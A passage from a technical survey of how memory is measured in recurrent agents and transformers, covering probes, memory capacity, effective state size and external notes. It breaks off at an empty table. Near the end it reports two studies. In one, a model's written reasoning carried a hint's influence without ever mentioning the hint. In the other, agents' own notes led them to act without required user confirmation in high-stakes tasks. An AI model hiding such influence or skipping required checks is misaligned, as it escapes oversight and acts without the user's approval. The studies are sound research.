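The map result did not clearly extend to agents with a depth camera. The untrained network scored slightly better than the trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but worse on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked areas (53.1% against 61.8%). This may be because an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them.

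The blind agents learned only from rewards for reaching the goal and making progress towards it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) decoded the past path of a GRU agent that searched for food in a large grid world, but they had also trained the agent to track its own position, so good position decoding is less surprising than it is for the blind agents. The agent's choices are better evidence that it used past information. It preferred to return to food patches that it had visited recently and that had yielded more food, and it kept track of such facts over hundreds or thousands of steps.

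### When a good score misleads

**The past can be guessed from the present.** Suppose a robot's position changes slowly, so that successive positions have a correlation of 0.99 and the correlation at lag k is 0.99^k. An agent with no memory, whose state is just a copy of the present position, would then have

R²_k = 0.99^(2k)

which is 0.82 at lag 10 and 0.37 at lag 50. The curve looks like a slowly fading memory, but it describes the robot's movement.

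Conditional probing controls for how well past observations can be predicted from the agent's current input. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the network's state, then subtract the first score from the second. For a memory test, the baseline is the agent's entire current input, including its previous action and the step number if it receives them. If the agent's state only copies this input, the second probe does no better than the first, so the conditional score is zero at every lag.

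Probing the state alone and subtracting the baseline's score penalises the state for leaving out what the present observation already reveals. An agent that stored only the part of the past that can't be predicted from the present observation could get a negative score. In RoBERTa, a language model, this comparison suggested that later layers lose information about a word's part of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lose only the information available from the word itself and keep the information derived from context.

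Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the R² that simple inputs can achieve, the ceiling is the R² that the full input can achieve, and the probe's score becomes

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling for a past observation is 1, because the full history contains that observation. The slow robot's floor at lag 10 is 0.82, so a raw score of 0.90 means that the state supplies only 44% of what the present leaves unknown. The ceiling may be much lower for something the agent has to infer, such as a floor plan, because a few collisions don't reveal the whole building.

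Both reference points can change with the data. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which required them to infer how much the true effects varied between studies. On unfamiliar data, the probe's R² for the studies' combined weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the weight. U rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² did not mean that the network's internal representation had deteriorated. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims that language models represent where places are, which statements are true, what kind of person is using them, and where the pieces are in a game of Othello. Some of the claims held up, while the input text alone largely explained others.

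**Untrained networks retain inputs too.** Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran a lagged probe on LSTMs that read sentences. From a single hidden state, the probe predicted which of about 1,000 words appeared a fixed number of steps away. LSTMs with random weights did better than every trained one. A random recurrent network mixes its inputs without favouring any, and a probe can often separate them again. Training seems to make a network discard the exact words in favour of more useful features. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) also found that an untrained LSTM did very well on many tests of what a sentence's representation contains.

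The control is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs, as Wijmans and colleagues did. If the untrained network scores as well, the information is in the state, but the probe result doesn't show that the agent learned to remember it. The two studies got different results from this comparison, probably because their probes looked for different things. One looked for a word, which is a raw input that a random network can hold. The trained network scored much higher when the probe looked for a floor plan, which has to be worked out from many inputs.

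Giving the probe less training data also helps separate the two cases. When Zhang and Bowman trained probes to label parts of speech, accuracy was 96.8% from the first layer of a trained language model and 93.8% from that of an untrained LSTM. With 1% of the labelled data, accuracy fell to 94.7% for the trained model and 74.5% for the untrained one, which shows that the probe on the untrained LSTM had learned much of the task itself when it had plenty of data.

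An agent may never use information that it stores, and comparing probe scores cannot rule this out. Suppose a network stores a cue in two units that always agree and bases its action only on the first. A probe that reads the second unit is perfectly accurate, yet the agent would act the same way if that unit were blank. Testing whether the agent uses the information requires changing it and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

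### When a bad score misleads

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. Small GRUs stored every symbol in the same part of the state, at a different scale for each position. The researchers compare this to the layers of an onion.

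A simplified version with two bits, each +1 or −1, shows why a linear probe fails:

h = b_1 + 0.1·b_2

If h = b_1 + 0.1·b_2, where b_1 and b_2 are each ±1, the sign of h gives b_1. Subtracting b_1 leaves 0.1·b_2, whose sign gives b_2, so both values can be recovered from h. But a linear probe for b_2 has an R² of only 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, because b_1 dominates the sum. The GRU recovers the symbols one at a time. Each symbol it outputs comes back as its next input, which lets it remove that symbol from its state and read the next one.

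A nonlinear probe for decoding the whole sequence at once failed on these GRUs as well, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered almost all of the sequence.

Csordás and colleagues confirmed the explanation by editing the state so that the GRU would repeat a different sequence. The table shows how often the GRU repeated the original sequence without error, and how often each of three kinds of edit produced the intended new one. The first edit assumes that the GRU keeps each symbol in its own linear part of the state, the second assumes this for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the third assumes the layered code.

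| Hidden units | Repeats the original | Single-symbol edit | Symbol-pair edit | Layered edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Large GRUs stored symbols linearly, so limited capacity may push a network towards the layered code. The code also suits only memories that the network recalls in a fixed order. Still, the smallest networks show that a failed probe is weak evidence of forgetting, especially when the agent's behaviour proves that it remembers.

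**Agents that keep a conclusion.** Imagine an agent that only has to know whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. It can store a single bit:

p_t = b_1 ⊕ b_2 ⊕ … ⊕ b_t

If the inputs are independent coin flips, then from the second step on the bit p_t is independent of each individual input, so no probe can recover a past input from it with more than 50% accuracy. Yet changing any single input, however old, would reverse p_t.

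The remedy is to probe for the conclusion, such as the number of cards seen in each category in CountRecall or the floor plan for a navigation agent. The researcher has to guess which conclusion the agent keeps, and a wrong guess gives another false negative. Replacing old inputs would show that p_t depends on all of them without requiring that guess.

A probe can also fail because the agent encodes the same information differently in new circumstances. Sobol Mark and colleagues' classifier had this problem when robots drifted away from the demonstrations. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* addresses it in drones that regain control after a temporary override. It fits one probe to states from normal flights and another to states from interrupted flights, then tests each on the kind of flight it was fitted to. If the second probe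 scores as well as the first, the interruption changed the encoding but left the same amount of linearly readable information. If it scores worse, information has probably been lost.

### Probing transformers

Lagged probes are almost meaningless when applied to a transformer's cache. In the first layer, the key and value for each past step are linear functions of that step's input, so a probe with access to the cache can usually recover the observation at any lag within the context, even if the transformer is untrained. A plot of probe accuracy against lag would therefore measure the context length rather than how far back the agent uses information.

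A better target is the vector at the present position, from which the model computes its output. An old observation can affect that vector only if attention has carried information forward from it, directly or through positions in between. Probing the vector at each layer shows where the information arrives. Karim and colleagues' classifier read this kind of state and recovered the correct value in many cases where the model's answer was wrong.

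Information stored at other positions may no longer affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image, using one vector for each image patch and a separate summary vector. In the middle layers, changing the vectors for object patches affected the model's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the vectors for the same patches, but changing them had no effect, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy would have missed the layers where the model used these vectors. By the final layers, attention apparently no longer passed their contents to the summary vector.

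Probes can also usefully target a conclusion drawn from the context, such as a belief state. Balcells and colleagues fitted linear probes for the belief state on 1,000 positions in each text and tested them on another 4,000. They compared the scores with those for shuffled and random belief states, and also considered whether the model might be tracking only the probabilities of the next letter. For one of their processes, those probabilities and the belief state are linear functions of each other, so linear probes could not show which one the model represented.

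A researcher could turn such a probe into a test of long memory by subtracting the belief state implied by the last five letters alone from the one implied by the full text, then probing for the difference.

### Editing the decoded direction

A linear classifier finds a direction in the agent's state for each possible value of a memory. To test whether the agent uses the memory, the researcher moves the state along these directions and lets the agent continue. If w_ball and w_key are the classifier's weights for "the first object was a ball" and "the first object was a key", the edit

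h′ = h + α·(w_key − w_ball)

makes the state look more like one from an episode that began with a key, by an amount that α controls. If the agent then turns towards the key, its choice depends on something that the edit changed.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's state has 32 numbers in each layer for every square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes on this state to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained similar probes for the agent's own movements. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could do little to solve the puzzle itself. The probes were far more accurate than probes that received the board instead of the agent's state.

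The decoded directions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, which looked like plans. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into carrying out new plans by altering the ones inside the network. This showed that the agent acts on the information the probes decode. Because the whole board is visible in Sokoban and the probes decode future moves, the study doesn't measure how far back the agent remembers.

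The same method works for past observations. Bloom and Bailey reversed their agent's choice by moving its record of the first object along such a direction. Csordás and colleagues made GRUs repeat symbols they had never received, using a layered edit that follows a more complicated rule than adding one fixed direction.

An edit needs controls, because any large enough edit can disrupt a network. A random edit of the same size should have much less effect, and the targeted edit should leave the rest of the agent's behaviour normal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) made both checks on components of a model's internal activity. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model reversed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of random ones, and the output stayed coherent. Removing components that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's output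 but not the model's behaviour. These last components correspond to the second unit in the example of the duplicated cue.

When an edit has no effect, the agent may still be using the memory. It may store another copy elsewhere, or the probe may have found a direction that correlates with the memory but that the agent doesn't use. Editing every copy that a probe can find makes the first problem less likely.

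Researchers also can't tell from a successful edit when the agent acquired the information. In a T-maze, the cue appears only once, so its age is clear. But a blind agent may bump into the same wall many times, and editing that wall in its memory could change its route even if it had forgotten every collision but the last. To find out, the researcher has to replace the earlier collisions in the agent's history, leave the latest one intact, and check whether the agent's memory of the wall changes.

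## Memory capacity and effective state size

A lagged probe gives a separate score for every lag. In the early 2000s, Herbert Jaeger proposed adding up these scores to get a single number, the network's memory capacity. He was studying echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights. Training adjusts only a linear readout, so such a network is useful only if a weighted sum of its units can recover the information about past inputs that the task requires.

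Jaeger's *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* defines the measure for a network that receives a stream of independent random inputs z_t. For each lag k, a readout w reconstructs the input from k steps ago as well as it can from the present state x_t:

MC_k = 1 − min_w E[(z_(t-k) − w·x_t)²] / Var(z_t)

MC = MC_0 + MC_1 + MC_2 + …

MC_k is the R² of the best linear probe for lag k, so it lies between 0 and 1. Jaeger sums MC_k from lag 1, but the totals below start at lag 0, as in Ballarin et al., so they include the present input.

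A network of N units has a memory capacity of at most N. We can mix and rescale the units' values into N uncorrelated quantities, each with a variance of 1. A linear readout can undo the mixing, so this doesn't change the capacity. MC_k is then the sum of these quantities' squared correlations with the input at lag k. Because the inputs are independent, each quantity's squared correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, so the capacity, which is the sum of MC_k over all lags, is at most N. This bound also holds for nonlinear networks.

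### The same total with different reach

For the linear unit x_t = a·x_(t-1) + z_t with inputs of variance 1, the state has a variance of 1/(1−a²) and a covariance of a^k with the input from k steps ago. The squared correlation is therefore

MC_k = (1 − a²)·a^(2k)

These values add up to 1 for every a between −1 and 1, so the total is the same for a unit that forgets within a few steps and one that remembers for hundreds.

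| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag 0 | 0.75 | 0.020 |
| Lag 1 | 0.19 | 0.020 |
| Lag 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.016 |
| Lag 100 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.003 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the total from lag 10 onwards | 0.0001% | 82% |

The unit with a = 0.99 has a long reach, but its state mixes so many inputs that a readout can recover only 2% of the variance of even the latest one. Weighted by capacity, the unit's average lag is a²/(1−a²), or about 49 steps. This is about half its mean gradient lag of 99, because capacity squares the gradient weights and so gives recent inputs more relative weight.

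Larger networks have the same trade-off. In a ring of N units, each unit multiplies its value by a factor ρ below 1 and passes it to the next. The last unit passes its value back to the first, which also receives the new input. Ballarin and colleagues give the exact capacity of this network, which is 1 − ρ^(2N) at each of the first N lags and is multiplied by ρ^(2N) each time the signal completes another lap. The table compares two such rings with a chain whose last unit discards its value.

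| Network of 400 units | Each lag from 0 to 399 | Each lag from 400 to 799 | Each lag from 800 to 1,199 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Ring, ρ = 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 400 |
| Ring, ρ = 0.9999 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 400 |

Jaeger observed this in a 400-unit linear network with a similar weight matrix, scaled to 0.999. Its capacity curve extended far beyond lag 400, but the score was only about 0.5 even for the most recent inputs.

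### Why linear networks almost always have full capacity

In a linear network x_t = A·x_(t-1) + C·z_t, the input from j steps ago enters the state along the direction A^j·C. The controllability matrix collects the first N of these directions:

R = (C, A·C, A²·C, …, A^(N-1)·C)

The rank of a linear recurrent network's controllability matrix is the number of linearly independent directions in which inputs can move the network's state. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) proved that the network's memory capacity equals this rank when the inputs are independent. Researchers had long assumed this without proof.

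When the rank is N, the argument takes a few lines. With inputs of variance 1, the covariance matrix of the state is

G = Σ_j (A^j·C)·(A^j·C)ᵀ

and the best readout for lag k achieves

MC_k = (A^k·C)ᵀ·G⁻¹·(A^k·C)

Each MC_k is a single number, so it equals the trace of the matrix G⁻¹·(A^k·C)·(A^k·C)ᵀ. Adding these matrices over all lags gives G⁻¹·G, the identity matrix, whose trace is N.

The rank falls below N only in special cases. For example, two separate units with the same multiplier a and the same input always hold the same value, so their joint capacity is 1. If the multipliers differ even slightly, the capacity is 2. When the entries of A and C come from continuous distributions, the network has full capacity with probability 1, so there is no reason to search for random linear designs with a higher total.

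### Measurements that contradicted the theory

Many researchers searched for such designs because they had measured memory capacities below N in linear networks. Ballarin and colleagues traced the discrepancy to numerical error, which can make the measured capacity too low or too high.

Simulations overestimate total memory capacity because, with limited data, N units will show some chance correlation with any input, even one the network has completely forgotten. In a simulation of T steps, the main term of the resulting error at lag k is N/(T − k). This is small at any one lag, but the total sums it over hundreds of lags. With 100 units, 1,000 steps and lags up to 500, the excess is about 69, compared with a true capacity of 100. With 10,000 steps, it is still about 5. Scoring a lagged probe on the episodes used to fit it causes the same problem.

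Calculating the capacity directly from A and C tends to underestimate the total. The vectors C, A·C, A²·C, ... point in increasingly similar directions, and for common kinds of random matrix the new part of each one shrinks faster than exponentially. Once that part is smaller than the computer's rounding error, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double precision, it is treated as zero and the computed rank is too low. Ballarin and colleagues avoid inverting G by first replacing these vectors with perpendicular ones that span the same space. They also prove that the capacity at each lag doesn't depend on the input weights C, as long as the network has full capacity, so they average over many random choices of C. With this method, the measured totals agree with the theory.

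Rounding errors also occur in the network itself, where they limit what it can remember. Jaeger measured a capacity of only about 120 in a random linear network of 400 units and attributed the shortfall to rounding during the network's updates. Adding a little noise to the state reduced the capacity much further.

Noise can greatly reduce memory capacity. Two units with the same input and multipliers of 0.5 and 0.51 have a total capacity of 2 in exact arithmetic, but the second unit adds capacity only through the tiny difference between their values. If each unit also receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step, the total falls to about 1.03. The later layers of a trained agent may therefore be unable to use much of the capacity calculated in exact arithmetic.

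### Changing the capacity by rescaling the input

Jaeger also reported that tanh networks had lower capacities than linear ones, and that reducing the input weights raised capacity. In *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) considered a network with fixed random weights and inputs of +σ or −σ with equal probability, and varied only σ. They showed that the capacity is N when σ is small enough and 1 when σ is large enough.

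Their proof uses a squashing function that is exactly linear near zero and exactly flat, at −1 or +1, far from zero. This is how tanh behaves on a computer with limited precision.

- When inputs are small, all the accumulated past inputs together never push a unit out of the linear range. The network then behaves exactly like a linear one and has a capacity of N.
- When inputs are large, the present input outweighs everything that arrives from other units. Every unit goes to −1 or +1 according to the sign of z_t alone, so the whole network has only two possible states. A readout recovers the present input perfectly and learns nothing about earlier ones.

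The theorem covers only these two extremes, which can be far apart. One example is a network of 30 units with a weight matrix of norm 0.95, input weights between 0.1 and 2 in size, and a squashing function that is linear up to 0.5 and flat beyond 2. The proof guarantees full capacity for σ below about 0.002 and a capacity of 1 for σ above about 72. For values in between, Ballarin and colleagues simulated 30-unit networks with three kinds of weight matrix. Some came close to full capacity, and all eventually fell to a capacity of 1 as the inputs grew.

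The lower value of 1 also depends on the inputs taking only two values. With normally distributed inputs, a saturated network retains only the sign of z_t. The sign accounts for 2/π of the variance of z_t, so the capacity approaches 2/π, or about 0.64. Gonon and colleagues' general lower bound for independent inputs is 0.

Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity has "no practical value" for comparing networks. This seems right for total capacity. In linear networks, the total nearly always equals the number of hidden units, which we already know. In nonlinear networks, rescaling the input, for example from metres to centimetres, can change the total completely.

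### What the curve over lags can still show

A researcher studying a trained agent has a narrower question than one comparing designs. The agent's weights are fixed and its environment determines the scale of its observations, so the rescaling result doesn't make the measurement arbitrary. Ballarin and colleagues allow that memory capacity may offer some insight into how a given model handles a given input sequence. For an agent, that means measuring the curve MC_k on recorded episodes and leaving out the total capacity.

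A researcher who used the standard test for memory capacity, which feeds in a new artificial random input at every step, would conclude that the one-unit latch forgets within a few steps. Yet the latch keeps its cue indefinitely when only zeros follow. If the random inputs are +2 or −2, each one can push the latch out of its resting state, and the capacity at lag 10 is less than 0.0001.

Real observations create a different problem because they depend on one another. In the example of the slow robot, a single unit that only copies the present position scores 0.99^(2k) at lag k, and these values add up to about 50. So the limit of N no longer holds. Gonon and colleagues prove a more general limit,

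MC ≤ N·(1 + 2·Σ_j |r_j|)

where r_j is the correlation between inputs j steps apart and the sum starts at j = 1. For the robot, that is 199 per unit. The curve therefore needs the same control for the present observation as any lagged probe.

### Nonlinear functions, noise and prediction

A unit that stores the product z_(t-1)·z_(t-2) of two past inputs, each +1 or −1, has a memory capacity of zero at every lag, just as a probe can't recover a single input from an XOR. Information processing capacity extends the measure to such cases by having the readout reconstruct polynomial functions of past inputs and adding up the scores for each degree. The degree 1 total is ordinary memory capacity, and the product above belongs to degree 2. The functions must be uncorrelated so that the scores don't count the same information twice. *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks*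 uses products of Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1.

*Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity* (Takasu and Aoyagi, 2025) explains that total capacity, summed over all degrees of nonlinearity, equals the number of units the readout uses, provided that past inputs alone determine the network's state. Because this total is fixed for a given readout size, a network that computes more nonlinear functions has less capacity left for plain recall. In simulations of large random networks, each unit added to the readout increased memory capacity by less than the one before, because the units' activities were correlated. Nonlinear capacity grew instead, starting with the lower degrees. A probe that reads twice as many units therefore won't necessarily recover twice as much of the past.

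Fisher memory measures how precisely an observer could estimate a past input from a noisy state. In a linear network that adds independent normal noise of variance s² to every unit at every step, its value at lag k is

F_k = (A^k·C)ᵀ·Q⁻¹·(A^k·C), where Q = s²·Σ_j A^j·(A^j)ᵀ

Q is the covariance of the state due to accumulated noise. For the one-unit example, F_k = (1−a²)·a^(2k)/s², which is the memory capacity curve divided by the noise variance. Unlike capacity, F_k doesn't depend on the inputs in a linear network. But Fisher information describes the effect of small changes, so in a nonlinear network it can miss latches, just as gradients do. In *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, Qin and Sharpee apply Fisher information to memories that keep changing instead of settling into fixed attractors, and track how information spreads between groups of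 units.

Increasing memory capacity can also make a network worse at prediction. Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, defines predictive capacity in the same way as memory capacity, but with future inputs as the targets. Predictive capacity is zero when inputs are independent, because past inputs don't help to predict future ones. Marzen therefore used inputs correlated over time, fed to a single linear unit with feedback weight W. The table gives the values from Marzen's formulas when the correlation between inputs t steps apart is e^(−0.1t).

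| Feedback weight W | Memory capacity | Predictive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| approaching 1 | 20.0 | 0 |

For these inputs, only the latest value helps predict the next ones, so the unit predicts best when it discards everything older. As the weight W approaches 1, the state becomes an average over the whole past, and the unit has its highest memory capacity but no ability to predict. With a second kind of input that combined fast and slow correlations, the best weight for prediction was about 0.8, while memory capacity was again highest as W approached 1. An agent that has learned to keep only what it needs may therefore have a lower memory capacity than one that stores its inputs indiscriminately.

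### Effective state size

Memory capacity counts past inputs that a readout could recover, including ones that never influence anything later. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, start from the influence of past inputs on future outputs. (They use "memory capacity" to mean the size of a model's state or cache, which is different from Jaeger's measure.)

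Many layers used in sequence models compute each output as a weighted sum of inputs:

y_i = Σ_(j≤i) T_ij·u_j

The matrix T is called the layer's operator. In a convolution the weights T_ij are fixed, while in attention and in models such as Mamba they depend on the input. For a position i, H_i is the block of T with the rows for outputs from i onwards and the columns for inputs before i. It contains every effect that the past has on the future through that layer. The effective state size at i is the rank of H_i.

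The rank of H_i has this meaning because past inputs to a recurrent layer can affect its future outputs only through its state. If the state has n numbers, one matrix maps past inputs to those numbers and another maps them to contributions to future outputs. H_i is the product of these two matrices, so its rank is at most n. Conversely, a matrix of rank r can be factored into two matrices with inner dimension r, so when the weights are fixed, a recurrent layer with a state of r numbers at that position can produce the same contributions.

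In a linear recurrent network, the first of those two matrices contains the same directions as the controllability matrix. The second adds the requirement that later outputs read from those directions. If a unit stores the past perfectly but the layer never reads from it, the unit can add to memory capacity but not to effective state size.

The effective state size measures how much information a layer carries at a given position, not how old that information is. For the linear unit, the weight from input j to output i is a^(i−j), the product of a factor that depends only on j and one that depends only on i. The matrix of weights from past inputs to later outputs therefore has rank 1 for any nonzero a. The table gives some cases with one number per input.

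| What the layer does | Lag of the information | Effective state size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear unit, a = 0.5 | mostly a few steps | 1 |
| Linear unit, a = 0.99 | up to hundreds of steps | 1 |
| Outputs one cue after 1,500 steps | 1,500 | 1 |
| Copy-10 | 10 | 10 |

By this measure, Copy-10 needs ten times as much memory as a T-maze with a 1,500-step corridor, although the T-maze requires a memory horizon 150 times as long.

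**Tolerance and entropy versions.** On a computer, rounding errors give almost every matrix full rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues work with the singular values of H_i, which measure how strongly it transmits along each of its independent directions. The tolerance version counts the singular values above a chosen threshold τ. The entropy version needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p_m, and computes

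exp(−Σ_m p_m·ln p_m)

If the singular values are 1, 1 and 0.01, the exact rank is 3, the tolerance version with τ = 0.1 gives 2, and the entropy version gives 2.06. The entropy version, which Parnichkun and colleagues use in most of their experiments, depends only on each singular value's share of the total. Three singular values of 0.001 would therefore give 3, even though the past would have almost no effect on the output. Like Temporal Range, the entropy version can make a very weak dependence on the past look substantial, so it is best reported with the size of the singular values.

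A standard attention layer's cache grows with the text, but its effective state size, measured by rank, can be much smaller. If every later token spreads its attention evenly over the first 1,000 tokens, the layer needs only the average of their values, and the rank is 1. If ten later tokens each attend to a different earlier token, the rank is 10. The calculation holds fixed the attention weights from one particular text, as a fixed-routing Jacobian does.

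The weights in H_i also depend on later inputs. A recurrent layer working in real time must update its state before later queries select which tokens to use, so it may need a larger state than the rank of H_i. For attention and Mamba, the effective state size is therefore a lower limit on the state size an equivalent recurrent layer would need.

### Effective state size and recall

Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models with standard attention layers and three recurrent kinds of linear attention layer. In linear attention, the state is a running sum of past information. The plain version never fades old information, the weighted version fades it at fixed learned rates, and the gated version adjusts the rates to the input.

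The main test was multi-query associative recall, in which a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must then give the values for several keys. Across models and difficulty levels, accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state size per pair than with available state size per pair. So when two models have equally large states, how much of its state each one uses helps predict which will recall more.

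As a single model trained, its effective state size and accuracy rose together when the task strained the available state. They were less closely related when the state was large and the task easy, because the model could already carry enough. Recurrent models failed in two ways. Some had too small a state, and their effective state size approached its limit. Others had spare capacity but never learned to use it. Only the first kind of failure requires a larger state. With 128 pairs to remember, the second kind affected the gated and weighted versions but not the plain one.

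Effective state size also predicted how well a layer could be compressed. Parnichkun and colleagues trained smaller layers to imitate gated linear attention layers with a state size of 256. The higher the original layer's effective state size, the worse the imitation, whatever the size of the smaller layer. We would expect this if effective state size captures how much information a layer carries.

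In language models, the effective state size dropped at tokens that separate one stretch of text from the next, which is consistent with the models discarding information that was no longer useful. The researchers compared four architectures by training a billion-parameter model of each under the same conditions. Standard attention had the clearest drops, followed by the gated and weighted versions, and the plain version had none. The models' ability to recall word pairs from earlier in the text followed roughly the same order, although perplexity was similar for the first three. This suggests that selective forgetting helps recall, but the evidence is limited because there were only four models and their architectures also differ in other ways.

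These results concern the outputs of individual layers, and the rest of the network may ignore what a layer carries.

We can also use the operator to measure reach by keeping only the columns for inputs at least k steps before position i and tracking how the effective state size falls as k grows. For Copy-10, it is 10 at k = 1 and drops by one with each further step, reaching zero at k = 11. For a linear unit in a long sequence, the exact rank stays at 1, but the single singular value is a^k/(1−a²). If we count only singular values above a tolerance of 0.01, the effective state size falls to zero at k = 8 when a = 0.5 and at k = 848 when a = 0.99.

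## Information an agent passes forward to itself

Memory capacity and effective state size describe what a network carries internally. An agent can also carry information outside its network by repeating it in an action, writing it down or leaving a mark in its surroundings, and observing that copy later. Two lags are then needed to describe how far back the information comes from. The reading distance is the number of steps back to the copy that the agent reads now, and the age of the information is the number of steps since it first reached the agent.

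The age of information can be very different from how far back an agent reads to get it. In Repeat First, the agent must keep repeating the first symbol of an episode that lasts up to 831 steps. By the end of the longest episode, the information is 830 steps old, but Ni and colleagues put the policy memory length at 2 because the agent can copy its own previous action. An agent that does this reads back one step at a time and carries the symbol to the end in 830 copies.

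If the agent copies the symbol at every step with 99.9% accuracy and never recovers from a mistake, it ends only 44% of the longest episodes with the right symbol. An agent with the same accuracy that copied the symbol once every 50 steps would need about 16 copies and would end 98% of those episodes with the right symbol.

### Marks in the environment

An agent may not need internal memory if it can change its future observations. *Learning Policies with External Memory* gives an agent a few memory bits that it can set with its actions and that appear in its later observations. With enough bits, a policy that uses only the current observation can behave optimally in a partially observable task. The policy's reading distance is zero even when the bits hold information from many steps earlier.

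In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent saw some other particular observation earlier. A folded page corner, for example, guarantees that the reader once saw that page unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about the next observation.

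They also trained agents to find a hidden goal in a grid. When the shortest path was visible, a simple learner with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. But the researchers had drawn that path, so it showed where the goal was and recorded nothing about the agent's past. In another experiment, the path was generated during the interaction, which is closer to an agent leaving a trail for itself. They report that this path also reduced the capacity an agent needed.

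### Relays through layers

A transformer can relay information internally, from one layer to the next. Suppose each layer attends to the present position and the w − 1 positions before it, and let R_l be the greatest lag that can affect a position after l layers. Before any attention, R_0 = 0. Each layer reads outputs of the layer below from up to w − 1 steps back, so

R_(l+1) = R_l + (w − 1), and therefore R_L = L·(w − 1)

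With 32 layers and a window of 512 tokens, the limit is 16,352 tokens. *LT2 (2026)* proves the same limit for a network that applies a single layer L times.

Agents usually use information from a much shorter span of the past than the maximum they could reach. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures (2026)* notes that the span actually used grows far more slowly than this maximum and favours recent tokens. One reason, according to *Block-Recurrent Transformers (2022)*, is that using distant text takes several steps of attention, which are harder to learn.

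DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether five language models could pass information forward in this way when the cache kept only the latest 512 positions. Each prompt stated a secret code followed by filler, and the model had to pick the code from four candidates. Just after the code became inaccessible, accuracy was 32% for the smallest model, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer. Some of the remaining cache entries had been computed while the code was still visible, so those entries could carry information about it. Recomputing everything from the last 512 tokens of text reduced accuracy to about chance.

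In a harder version, at least 512 tokens of filler separated the code from the instruction that identified it, and both had left the cache. Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three stayed near the 25% expected by chance.

A window ablation of a transformer must recompute the network's state from the raw tokens in the window, because if the experimenter only deletes old cache entries, the remaining ones may still contain information from before the window.

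### Reasoning, notes and summaries

Language models that reason in writing read their own earlier text as they continue. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted increasingly long portions of each under the same question with the hint removed. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The written reasoning had carried the hint's influence forward, but searching the text for the hint would not have revealed this.

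An agent's notes can carry information from one session to another and change it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores for a simulated user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes, which the researchers loaded into new sessions with high-stakes tasks. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in under 1% of episodes. With its own notes, it did so in about 80% of the tasks that called for asking the user first.

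The new sessions contained none of the original conversation, so a window ablation within a session could not show how old the information was. Under the researchers' rubric, 93% of 599 notes were also broader than the user's instruction. On tasks with a single decision, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with the notes as with the raw transcript. However, a note's breadth did not consistently predict unsafe actions, so broader wording may explain only part of the difference.

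Agents can also replace their history with summaries. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues trained a navigation agent that wrote 32 summary vectors after each segment of about 256 steps and could then no longer read that segment's observations. Its success rate was 7.5% higher than that of a transformer that kept the full history, and it kept an eighth as many tokens. During training, gradients passed back through the summary vectors. Ordinary gradients can't pass through a summary made of words in the same way, because choosing a word is a discrete step.

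### What each measure shows

The table gives the lag each measure would show for an agent that needs an old fact and reads only the latest copy of it. The gradients are computed with the later record held fixed.

| Relay | Window ablation | Gradient | Probe of the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
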